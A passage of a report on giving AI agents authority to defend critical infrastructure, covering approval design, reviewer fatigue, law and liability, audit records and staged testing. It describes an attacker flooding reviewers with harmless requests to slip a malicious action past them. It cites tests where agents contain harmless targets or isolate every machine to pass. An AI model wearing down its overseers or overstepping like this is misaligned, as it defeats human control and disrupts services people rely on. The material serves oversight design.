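People who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Prompt fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because this group saw about 11 prompts on average, while those who approved everything individually saw 18. Yan did not assign all of the rule-writing group at random, and buying a lounge pass matters much less than disconnecting a substation. Even so, an operator should be wary of a permissions table full of "ask first", because each such entry postpones a decision to a time when the person may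 have less opportunity to think.

Referring too many actions can still make the reviewer less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 percent. By the 45th request, the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 60 percent. In a set of 125 actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through when every action was referred, compared with 42 percent when 64 percent of actions were referred. An attacker can exploit this by generating harmless requests to tire the reviewer. With 50 such requests, a malicious action got past the reviewer 40 percent of the time under a policy that referred most routine actions, and never under one that referred about a quarter of them.

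Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the numbers are only illustrative. But companies that sell agents report the same difficulty. The Singapore Consensus notes that Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that users start to approve requests without scrutiny. It also notes that Microsoft favours referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

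Failures outside the laboratory follow a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, people had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

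Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, differs from fatigue. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which reports on this line of research, found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

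Experts seem to resist bad advice better than other people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker where experts did something close to their real work. This is encouraging for an operator whose engineers know the plant, but less so for one that sends overnight requests to an outside contractor.

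None of these experiments put plant engineers in charge of an agent that proposed disconnecting equipment. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) comes closer, since it put 92 people in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant and gave one group of 23 an AI support system. But most participants were engineering students, and the task was to respond to process alarms rather than approve an agent's security actions.

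Reviewers do better when they can check the evidence quickly. Banstola and her colleagues spent 14 months in the university's security team and let other analysts use their agent for the last four months. The agent presented its evidence as an analyst would, with screenshots of what it had looked up. Analysts reused its output in the closing report in more than 90 percent of the cases where they used the agent, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time per case. The high reuse could mean that the agent was usually right or that analysts trusted it too readily, and the study had no comparison group to show which. The time saving is also based on analysts' own estimates of how long the work took before.

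For the substation, a good request would include what the isolation cuts off, how long the grid can manage without it, the evidence for an attack and, most importantly at night, what will happen if nobody replies.

### An unstaffed night shift

The May guidance recommends that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain, but there may be nobody to receive the referral at 3 a.m. The median response time of 28.7 minutes in Canale's simulation came from an assumed pattern of working hours, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly a team that goes home at 6 p.m. would respond.

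Several permissions work differently at night if no staff are on duty. An agent that must ask before acting has to wait until morning, and an agent that may act under supervision is in effect acting alone, because nobody is there to notice a mistake. An operator therefore needs separate permissions for the night, though not all of them need to be stricter. For example, blocking a contractor's remote access is less disruptive at night if no maintenance is due.

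For a temporary isolation, the time limit has to satisfy

time for a person to respond < time limit < time before the isolation causes harm.

The water utility's pumps keep running for 30 minutes without their control server, and by day an engineer can respond within the 20-minute isolation limit. If the on-call engineer needs 45 minutes at night, a 20-minute isolation would end 25 minutes too early and let the intruder back in. An isolation long enough to keep the intruder out until the engineer responds would stop the pumps. But the reservoirs hold about ten hours of water, so on an ordinary night the utility could allow a one-hour isolation and accept that the pumps will stop for half an hour, except in a district whose reservoir is empty for cleaning.

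If no safe limit exists, the agent should by default leave the equipment running, call the on-call engineer and restrict whatever it can without stopping the service. The operator then accepts that an intruder may do damage before anyone arrives. An operator that cannot accept this risk has to pay for night cover or change the plant. Electricity companies have another option, because their control rooms normally have staff all night even when the security team does not. A control-room engineer can judge whether the grid can spare a segment, but needs a plain explanation of the evidence for an attack.

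### A lost connection

An attack, a fault or the agent's own isolation of a network can cut the agent off from its approver, its readings or the equipment it controls.

When the agent can't reach a person, the safer default is for it to keep only the low-risk actions it could already take alone, continue recording what it detects and raise the alarm by another route, such as a mobile network. This fits the May guidance, which recommends that agents keep partial functionality when something fails. If the agent gained authority when it lost contact, an attacker who wanted it to disconnect a substation could cut the communication link and then stage a convincing attack. If it shut down completely, an attacker could disable the defence by cutting the same link.

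If the agent loses its readings, it can no longer check whether an action is safe or has worked, so it should not start any new actions. Physical protection, such as the substation's relays, must not depend on the agent.

The firewall needs its own timer for temporary isolations. If the timer runs inside the agent, a crash could make a 15-minute isolation permanent. The firewall must also be able to restore the connection without instructions from the far side of the block. Otherwise the agent could cut off the route staff would use to reverse its action, and someone would have to drive to the substation.

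## Legal duties and responsibility for automated actions

Much of the advice on when a person should approve an agent's actions is voluntary, so an operator still has to find out what the law requires. Laws on critical infrastructure mostly require operators to protect their systems, keep records and report incidents. Few specify which defensive actions software may take on its own.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both make it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorisation, and neither has a general exception for a company under attack. An agent may therefore block a hostile server, but it may not break into it to stop the attack. The server often belongs to an innocent owner whose machine the attacker has hijacked. An operator should not give its agent any tool that could break into other people's computers, even if using the tool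 requires approval.

Some professional licensing rules also restrict who may run a plant. US federal guidelines for state licensing schemes require a certificate for people who make process-control decisions that affect the quality or quantity of drinking water. An agent cannot hold a certificate, and it is unclear whether a certified engineer who sets the agent's limits in advance counts as having made the agent's decisions.

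### The EU AI Act and cybersecurity software

The main requirements of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to AI systems it classes as "high-risk". Their makers must manage risks, document the design, build in logging and allow for human oversight. One entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This entry does not include hospitals, although other parts of the Act cover many medical devices.

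The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger them, whatever its purpose. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the second test can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

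A defence agent might fall outside the class because, under recital 55 of the Act's explanatory preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give several examples of excluded software. One is a decoy system that identifies and neutralises cyber threats in real time. Another monitors an electricity grid's communications network and alerts security staff, independently of the equipment that controls the grid.

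The Commission would also limit the infrastructure entry to organisations that a government has designated as critical under CER. A small waterworks without that designation could then use the same agent as a large one and not be subject to the high-risk rules.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) date from May 2026. According to their general part, even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

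### An agent that can stop a pump

Suppose a European water company that its government has designated as critical is choosing between four versions of an agent.

| What the agent can do | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watch network traffic and alert staff | Not high-risk | Its purpose is solely cybersecurity |
| Isolate office laptops | Not high-risk | Its purpose is the same, and a mistake endangers nobody |
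| Isolate a pump controller, which makes the pump stop | Unclear | Its purpose is cybersecurity, but a mistake could endanger people |
| Stop a pump when the pressure looks dangerous | High-risk | It directly prevents physical harm |

For the third version, the company could rely on recital 55. But a recital helps explain a law's articles and cannot override them, and the definition in the articles includes any component whose malfunction endangers health. A wrongly stopped pump could endanger health if the pressure fell far enough. The company could reply that the legislators kept recital 55 when they changed the definition, so they presumably still wanted to exclude cybersecurity tools. Both readings are reasonable, and no court has yet ruled on which is correct.

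The European Commission's draft tends to favour the company because it requires a direct safety role. However, it predates the amended definition by two months, and its examples are not entirely consistent. It excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which seems to exclude any defence against an attacker. Yet it classes perimeter cameras and radar at an electricity site as high-risk.

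The outcome may depend on backup equipment, because under the draft the assessment should consider whether an independent system could prevent the harm. The company's case is stronger if its reservoirs hold many hours of water and station staff can restart the pumps by hand, and weaker if the pump supplies a district directly.

The high-risk class depends on what the system is for, so adding an approval step would not take the agent out of it. A vendor also could not avoid the class by selling one agent that detects attacks and another that stops the pumps, because the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

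An operator can also become subject to the high-risk rules through its own use of a product. If a vendor sells an agent for office networks and a water company connects it to pumps, the company may have changed the product's purpose. Under Article 25, a customer that makes a system high-risk in this way takes on the legal duties of its maker. The July amendments require the original vendor to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Many vendors will presumably include that restriction in their terms, so an operator should check for it before connecting an agent to a plant.

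### What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

As Sharma and Pursiainen note, the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Oversight can include built-in limits that the system cannot override, and the people in charge of it need suitable competence, training and authority. An agent could therefore comply if it waits for approval, or if it isolates a controller in one second and an engineer can reconnect the controller before harm begins. The Act does not list which actions an operator should place under each arrangement.

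The Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank. But the July amendments postponed the main high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. These requirements now apply to infrastructure uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028.

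Some agents will be exempt from the requirements for longer. A system already on the market by the relevant date must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union also exempts all later units of the same type and model if a single unit was sold in time. A vendor that sold its first agent in November 2027 could therefore still sell unchanged copies in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Vendors often replace the language model inside an agent, though, and the amendments do not settle whether that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were previously exempt, which could affect municipal waterworks.

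Vendors and operators of any agent, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. They need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For a defence agent, this duty should at least mean that the engineer who approves an isolation knows how the agent can be wrong.

### Configuration changes on the North American grid

NERC's CIP-010 standard is more specific about one kind of action. It governs changes to the configuration of high and medium impact systems. Under CIP-010-4, a company records a baseline for each system, which lists its operating system or firmware, commercial software, custom software, open network ports and installed patches. When a change departs from the baseline, the company must:

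1. authorise and document the change;
2. identify beforehand which required security controls the change could affect;
3. check afterwards that those controls still work, and record the result;
4. update the baseline within 30 days.

Before installing software or a patch, the company must also verify its source and check that nobody has tampered with it, if the supplier provides a way to do so. For high impact systems, the company must normally test the change first, and it must check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

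An agent might find a flaw in a control-centre server and try to install a patch within five minutes. CIP-010 does not mention AI or explicitly require a person to authorise each patch separately, but its examples of acceptable evidence include an electronic approval from an authorised person or group. A company might argue that its managers had approved a narrow class of patches in advance, but it would still need evidence that the required checks were done for each patch. An agent could keep many of those records, perhaps more reliably than a busy engineer, but it would have difficulty properly testing a change to a high impact system in five minutes.

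CIP-007, the standard that covers system security, gives an operator 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or plan some other protection. An operator that lets an agent patch immediately therefore acts faster than the standard requires, and may find it harder to meet its testing duties.

Many containment actions fall outside CIP-010's change process. Closing a network port on a server alters the baseline, but blocking an address at a firewall usually does not. CIP-005, which covers network boundaries, requires a company to give a reason for traffic it allows through, but not for traffic it blocks. Closing an unused port could therefore require more paperwork than cutting a control centre's link to a substation. The standards were written to keep intruders out, so a company has to find its own way to control an agent that blocks too much.

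CIP-010 may also apply to the agent itself, because software that controls or monitors electronic access to these systems needs its own baseline. If the agent does either, the company would have to authorise and document new versions of it. This could be difficult if the agent is a cloud service whose vendor changes the model without telling customers.

NERC's November 2024 white paper on real-time operations discusses AI in control rooms but imposes no requirements. NIST's work is also voluntary for private operators. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations in any sector identify and manage risks. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile can help an operator find missing safeguards, but it does not list permitted actions.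 The AI guidance that NIST proposes for its OT guide is still at an early stage.

### The allied principles for plants

The most relevant guidance for plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. The guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable or invent information. People remain responsible for functional safety, which means preventing physical equipment from harming people or property.

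The principles cover an agent that decides whether to override a chlorine shutdown. It is less clear whether they cover an agent that isolates a pump controller, since that is a security decision that can have a physical result. An operator that wants to follow the principles should probably treat the isolation as a safety decision if a mistake could injure someone.

The agencies advise limiting active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They do not rule out active control, since they also give advice for cases where AI updates control logic. In those cases, the operator should add points where a person can intervene, for example when a reading passes a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. The operator should also decide in advance when to abandon the AI and return to ordinary automation or manual control.

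CISA and its partners also prefer to send data out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back in, which would restrict many defence agents more than the advice on approval. An agent outside the plant can study the data and warn people, but it cannot isolate a controller directly. Yet the agencies list autonomous defence of both IT and OT among the uses of AI on business networks. An operator could follow both parts of the guidance by letting the agent send a request to a separate program at the plant's boundary, which accepts only a few kinds of isolation.

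The disclaimer at the end makes all of this advice voluntary. BP and several companies that sell AI-based security, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it, so it is hard to dismiss as the view of officials who dislike the technology.

### Low-risk tasks and national defence

The May 2026 guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This seems to conflict with Britain's plans for Cyber Shield, in which agents would defend critical networks, even though the NCSC helped produce both.

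Timing explains part of the difference. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour from agents until security practices, tests and standards mature. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's access in phases. Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, so it would conflict less with this guidance if its agents began by giving advice and gained other powers later.

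"Low-risk" can also describe the action rather than the network. Blocking a known malicious address on a power company's office network is low-risk even though the company is critical. This reading fits Chismon's proposal to automate the least risky actions first. But the conflict remains, because the guidance also advises against giving agents broad access to critical systems, and a national defence that coordinates agents across many operators might need extensive access.

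The guidance opens by advising organisations to keep to low-risk tasks, but it also includes safeguards for high-stakes actions. These are evidently meant for organisations that go further, since those following the opening advice would not need them.

An operator that lets an agent isolate controllers on its own breaks no law merely by ignoring the guidance. The guidance is general material about IT environments, refers readers to the December principles for OT, and carries a notice that it is not legal advice. The agencies also accept no liability for losses from relying on it. Voluntary guidance can still matter after an accident, because a court deciding whether an operator took reasonable care may consider what national agencies recommended. The operator would then have to explain why it let the agent act alone, and its ratings and test results would be its best evidence.

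### Who may have to answer

Suppose an agent mistakes a contractor's work for an attack and cuts a substation's control link, leaving a town without power for three hours. Several parties might share responsibility.

| Party | Why it might have to answer | What might limit its responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | It chose the agent, set its permissions and owes duties to customers and regulators | Proof of reasonable care, or legal limits on claims for power cuts |
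| Vendor | The agent was defective, or the vendor exaggerated what it could do | A cap in the contract, or misuse by the operator |
| Integrator | It connected the agent wrongly or gave it too much access | Instructions from the operator, or its own contract |
| Approving employee | They approved the action carelessly or broke a procedure | Poor information, too little time, or the employer's responsibility for its staff |

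Regulators usually hold the operator responsible first. NERC holds a registered company responsible for meeting its standards even when a contractor does the work. Under NIS2, the management body of an essential or important entity must approve and oversee the entity's cybersecurity measures, and members of that body can be held liable for failures. A board would therefore be unwise to leave decisions about an agent's permissions entirely to the security team.

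Recovering the cost from a vendor can be difficult. After the 2024 outage, Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia over losses it put at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had already written that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its claims, including one for gross negligence, which contractual caps often do not cover. An operator should settle liability terms before buying an agent, while it still has some bargaining power.

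A new EU product liability directive will soon give European consumers another way to claim compensation. It makes software companies liable for defective products, including AI, even if nobody proves negligence, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or damage to private property. If a defective agent caused a water main to burst and flood a house, the household might claim under the directive, but the water company couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

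Integrators, the firms that install an agent and connect it to an operator's systems, may have made the decisive mistake even if they neither built nor ran the software. For example, they might have given the agent a credential for the whole plant when it needed access to only one firewall. The December principles advise operators to define the roles of AI makers, equipment suppliers and integrators throughout a system's life. They also recommend requiring vendors by contract to disclose the AI features in their equipment, report any sign that the AI might act inappropriately, and let the operator switch those features off. An operator that cannot switch them off could be held responsible for an agent it never chose to use.

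The employee who approves an action may be the easiest person to blame, despite having the least power over the system. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against inattentive drivers.

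An engineer who approves isolations at night is in a similar position, especially if the agent sends many requests and explains them badly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's May guidance recommends assigning responsibility for errors clearly in advance. Doing so gives the operator someone to blame without making the action safer, unless the named person can refuse a request, has time to examine it and knows what the equipment does.

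### Whether the law assumes a human decision

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that existing rules depend on a person observing an incident, weighing the options and authorising a response. When an agent isolates part of a substation within milliseconds, nobody makes that decision at the time. Responsibility is spread among the people who designed, configured, supplied and owned the system, so a regulator may not be able to identify one person who made the decision. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose moving accountability to the design stage, when people set the agent's limits.

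A company can be held liable for what its automated tools do. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong fare information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim and does not bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to an AI agent that cuts off a customer's electricity.

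The electric grid's rules are a better model because they already cover machines that act before anyone can approve. Under NERC's PRC-004 standard, a company whose breaker has opened has 120 days to find out whether its protection equipment operated incorrectly. If it did, the company must look for the cause and plan a correction. The owner has a legal duty to set the equipment properly and learn from its errors, and regulators don't have to find a person who decided to open the breaker.

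Automating an action doesn't free the operator of responsibility, so Yazdinejad and his co-authors overstate the problem when they write that agentic defence "invalidates" the assumption behind current frameworks. They are right, however, that an agent makes fault harder to prove. Engineers can tell from a relay's settings what it should have done, but they may disagree about whether an agent acted unreasonably on the evidence it had. There is also no agreed standard for how often an agent can be wrong before its operator counts as careless.

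Assigning responsibility is even harder when several agents work together. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of a decision and the result is wrong. Their logs are fragmented, so investigators cannot tell which agent or design choice caused the error. The operator might still have to compensate customers, but without that information it would struggle to recover money from a vendor or prevent a repeat.

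### Records that allow someone to reconstruct an action

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose an audit trail linking the original event to the data the agent received, the agent's assessment and the action it took. The record should include the versions of the model and the policy in force, and cryptography should protect it from alteration.

If a substation's maintenance network were isolated by mistake, a useful record might show that the agent received an alert at 02:14:03, looked up two logs, estimated a 95 percent chance of an attack and asked to isolate the network for 15 minutes. It would also show which rule allowed the isolation, when the firewall acted and when an engineer restored the link. Investigators could then see whether the mistake came from the alert, the agent's assessment or the rule.

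An operator has to save an agent's inputs at the time of an event, because repeating the event later may not show what happened. The May guidance warns that an agent may respond differently to the same prompt because of randomness in the model or changes in its surroundings. The operator also cannot use the agent's own explanation in place of the saved inputs.

If an agent isolates a substation through an engineer's account, the action will appear in the log as the engineer's. The December principles recommend giving the AI an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The May guidance describes a scenario in which an intruder misuses a trusted agent to approve payments, and the log looks legitimate because it correctly records the agent's name. A plant's log should therefore also record who or what prompted the agent to act.

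The binding rules on records are less detailed. Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, operators will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. NERC requires 90 days of security logs for the most important systems, and companies generally keep evidence of compliance for three years. These minimums may be too short for a lawsuit that begins two years after a power cut. Keeping everything is expensive because agents produce long, repetitive logs, so an operator might keep full records only for actions that changed something.

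### Reporting an agent's mistake

Operators often have to report successful attacks, but it is less clear whether they must report a harmful defensive action when there was no attacker. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not there was an intruder. If an agent's mistake severely interrupted the water supply, the company would probably have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

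US law is less clear about whether a company must report a mistake by its own agent. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for incident reports to CISA within 72 hours, under rules that CISA must write. Its definition of an incident covers harm to information systems "without lawful authority". A company's own agent normally has authority to act on the company's network, so its mistake might not qualify. If the mistake cuts power, other rules could still require a report. For example, power companies must notify the Department of Energy when more than 50,000 customers lose electricity for at least an hour, even if there was no cyberattack.

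Some grid incidents have a much shorter deadline. Under CIP-008, a company has one hour to notify the industry's information-sharing centre and CISA after it determines that an attack is reportable. If an agent detects an attack at 2 a.m., when no security staff are present, and an engineer first reads the alert at 8 a.m., regulators may have to decide whether the company knew about the attack at 2 a.m. or only at 8 a.m. An operator can avoid that dispute by having the agent phone someone whenever it takes a serious action.

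The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, but within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The operator must inform the maker. The word "irreversibly" could exclude many power cuts that last a few hours, even costly ones, and the duty does not cover agents that do not count as high-risk.

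### Neighbouring operators and countries

Isolating a system can also affect people who never agreed to the agent's rules. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of an agent that isolates a substation or reroutes traffic in one country and disrupts the grid in another. The second country might suspect a hostile act. International norms for cyberspace mainly concern the conduct of states, but the agent may belong to a private company and may have acted without any official's knowledge.

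They propose that operators agree on terms, audit standards and communication channels beforehand, and notify neighbours when an automated action could affect them. NIS2 already provides part of this, because national authorities must inform the others when a significant incident affects more than one EU country. But that notice comes after the event, and a neighbouring control room may need to respond within seconds.

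People have caused this kind of harm without any AI. On 4 November 2006, the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line across the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass safely. The company had brought the switching forward and told neighbouring grid companies late, and nobody had checked the new arrangement properly. Other lines overloaded, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power, some as far away as Spain.

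EU rules now require transmission companies to coordinate corrective actions that affect their neighbours. These rules restrict an AI agent as much as an engineer, even though they were not written for AI. An agent that has to isolate a connection within one second has no time to consult a foreign control room, so the companies would have to agree in advance which lines and links it may disconnect. The agent would have to leave any other connection in place and call the control room.

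## Testing an agent and changing its autonomy over time

Operators usually widen an agent's autonomy in steps, starting with tests in which it cannot affect the service. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's May guidance recommends such phases and advises organisations to keep evaluating the agent so that they know when to extend or reduce its autonomy.

Suppose a district-heating company pipes hot water from a boiler plant to 20,000 homes and wants an agent that can isolate machines ranging from office laptops to the heat-control server. That server sets how much heat the boilers supply, and without it homes would eventually go cold.

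### Six steps from replay to live action

| Step | What the agent does | Evidence the step should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Works through records of past incidents | Attacks found and missed, and actions it would have taken wrongly |
| Simulated network | Defends a copy of the network against staged attacks | Attacks contained, time taken and services interrupted |
| Shadow running | Sees live data beside staff but cannot act | Agreement with staff, and wrong actions proposed on ordinary days |
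| Recommendation | Proposes actions that staff accept, change or refuse | How often staff change or refuse a proposal, and how each case turned out |
| Action on low-rated systems | Isolates office laptops | Harm from mistakes, and the time staff need to reverse them |
| Wider action | Takes on one more action or group of systems | The same evidence again, for the new action or group |

Replaying a past incident is easy, but the recorded intruder cannot react to the agent. If the agent would have isolated the first infected machine, the replay cannot show what the intruder would have tried next. A language model may also have read about a famous incident during training, so the company's own unpublished incidents make better tests.

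The simulated network needs quiet periods as well as attacks. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by isolating every machine, which would stop every intruder. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which tests AI that repairs vulnerable software, separately counts attacks that failed only because the repair broke the service. The heating company should likewise keep a separate count of attacks that failed only because isolating a machine broke the service. In its August guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends testing with noisy and incomplete data, and checking how staff would carry on if the agent failed or an intruder took it over.

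Shadow running gives the best evidence about false positives, since ordinary working days include plenty of harmless activity. The company can run the agent in shadow on the heat-control server from the start, because it cannot do harm in shadow. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared between people and agents, recommends checking whether results stay stable across shifts and teams, but leaves each organisation to decide what result is good enough.

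Approval rates can mislead at the recommendation step. Suppose the agent always proposes isolating a machine for eight hours, and the engineer always shortens this to one before approving it. The approval rate is 100 percent, but the agent would make the same mistake every time if it acted alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore also measures how many proposals people approve unchanged and how many actions are correct. Correctness matters most, because reviewers sometimes approve bad proposals.

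An agent should have no say in its own promotion to greater autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* requires the evidence for promotion to come from sources the agent does not control, such as protected logs or tests it has not seen. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also requires a person to authorise each promotion and record it.

### Agents that act too readily

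Much of the early testing took place in simulators. In the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2021, entrants built software to defend a simulated network. The competitions helped researchers compare methods, but a simulator leaves out many of the delays, missing records and failed commands of a real network. Researchers tried to make several experiments in 2026 more realistic.

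*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models on 40 simulated incidents each. The models could search logs and emails, isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account while a simulated attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data.

| Model | Incidents in which it took a containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong containment action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% |
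| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% |

All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets too. They checked trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38 to 54 percent of their containment actions. Newer models may show more restraint. Barnes did not include a human or rule-based baseline or measure disruption to a working service. Every case contained a real attack, so the right-hand column does not show the rate of false alarms when there is no attack.

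Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, measured disruption directly. They built an office network of 37 virtual machines, with simulated staff who sent emails and opened files, and ran 134 two-hour attacks. Their agents had learned by trial and error in a simulator and were not language models. They could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

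Throughout each attack, the score added one penalty for every machine the attacker controlled and another for every machine the defender had shut down or cut off, so lower scores are better. The "narrow" attacker headed for one payroll server, while the "broad" attacker explored more of the network. The table gives average scores with simulated staff at work.

| Defender | Narrow attack, total cost | Of which disruption | Broad attack, total cost | Of which disruption |
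|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
| Agent trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

The better agent reduced the damage from the broad attack by 72 percent, but the disruption it caused offset much of that gain. Against the narrow attack, the total harm was twice as high as with no defence at all. False alerts were a large part of the problem. While simulated staff were working, the detection rules wrongly reported a given attack step in an average of 3.3 percent of half-minute intervals. The people coped much better, although only five took part.

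The experiment also shows why a test needs a "do nothing" baseline. For several rounds the attacking software was broken and did almost nothing, but the researchers credited their defenders with stopping it. They found the fault only when they ran the network without a defender. In another early version, isolating a machine also blocked its security alerts, so the agent could no longer see what was happening on it.

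### Experiments with industrial equipment

Few experiments cover OT, and Finner and colleagues note that several commercial products for autonomous resilience do not cover it either. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tested a defender on two networks that joined Windows office systems to industrial controls, one for power distribution and one for a water tank. The defender first applies fixed rules to familiar signs of attack. A language model then looks for anything the rules missed, using a short summary of the evidence and a record of earlier actions.

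The test used seven attacks against three arrangements: no defence, the rules alone, and the rules with the language model. Six of the attacks had a specific target, such as circuit breakers or financial files. The rules alone protected the target in four of these, and the full system protected it in all six.

The language model made the difference in only two attacks, both thefts of files. The fixed rules were enough in all four attacks on physical equipment. An operator that mainly wants to protect its plant should therefore test a simple playbook of fixed rules alongside any agent, since the playbook may protect it with less risk.

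These success rates come from very few trials. Boboila and her colleagues ran three of the seven attacks once and the other four three times, and their attacker did not adapt to the defence. They do not report a false-positive rate for a period without an attack. The penalty for isolating or restarting healthy machines lowers their overall score by at most 20 percent, so an agent can cause considerable disruption and still score well.

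In a separate trial, a small language model received raw security logs and could propose actions but not carry them out. Only 18 of its 469 proposals were correct, and it proposed isolating the defender's own machine 313 times. When given the summary instead of the logs, the same model proposed four actions, all correct. An operator therefore has to test the whole system, including the data feed, because changing the data can make a good model dangerous.

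In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built a software copy of a plant with two water tanks. Their agent could observe only how much traffic passed between parts of the network. It could reset a control-room computer, reset a tank's process or reset everything. They tested the agent against three types of attacker, with 20 runs for each, and compared it with an idealised defender that could see every move. In simulation, they also compared it with a simple threshold rule.

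The best version beat the rule and came close to the idealised defender, but it did less well on the software copy of the plant than in the simpler simulator where it was trained. Le and Stadler report total costs, not a success rate or a false-positive rate. Those costs account for the temporary interruptions a reset can cause, but the experiment does not yet include operational safety limits. The results are encouraging for detecting and removing an intruder, but they don't show that the agent would be safe in a working plant.

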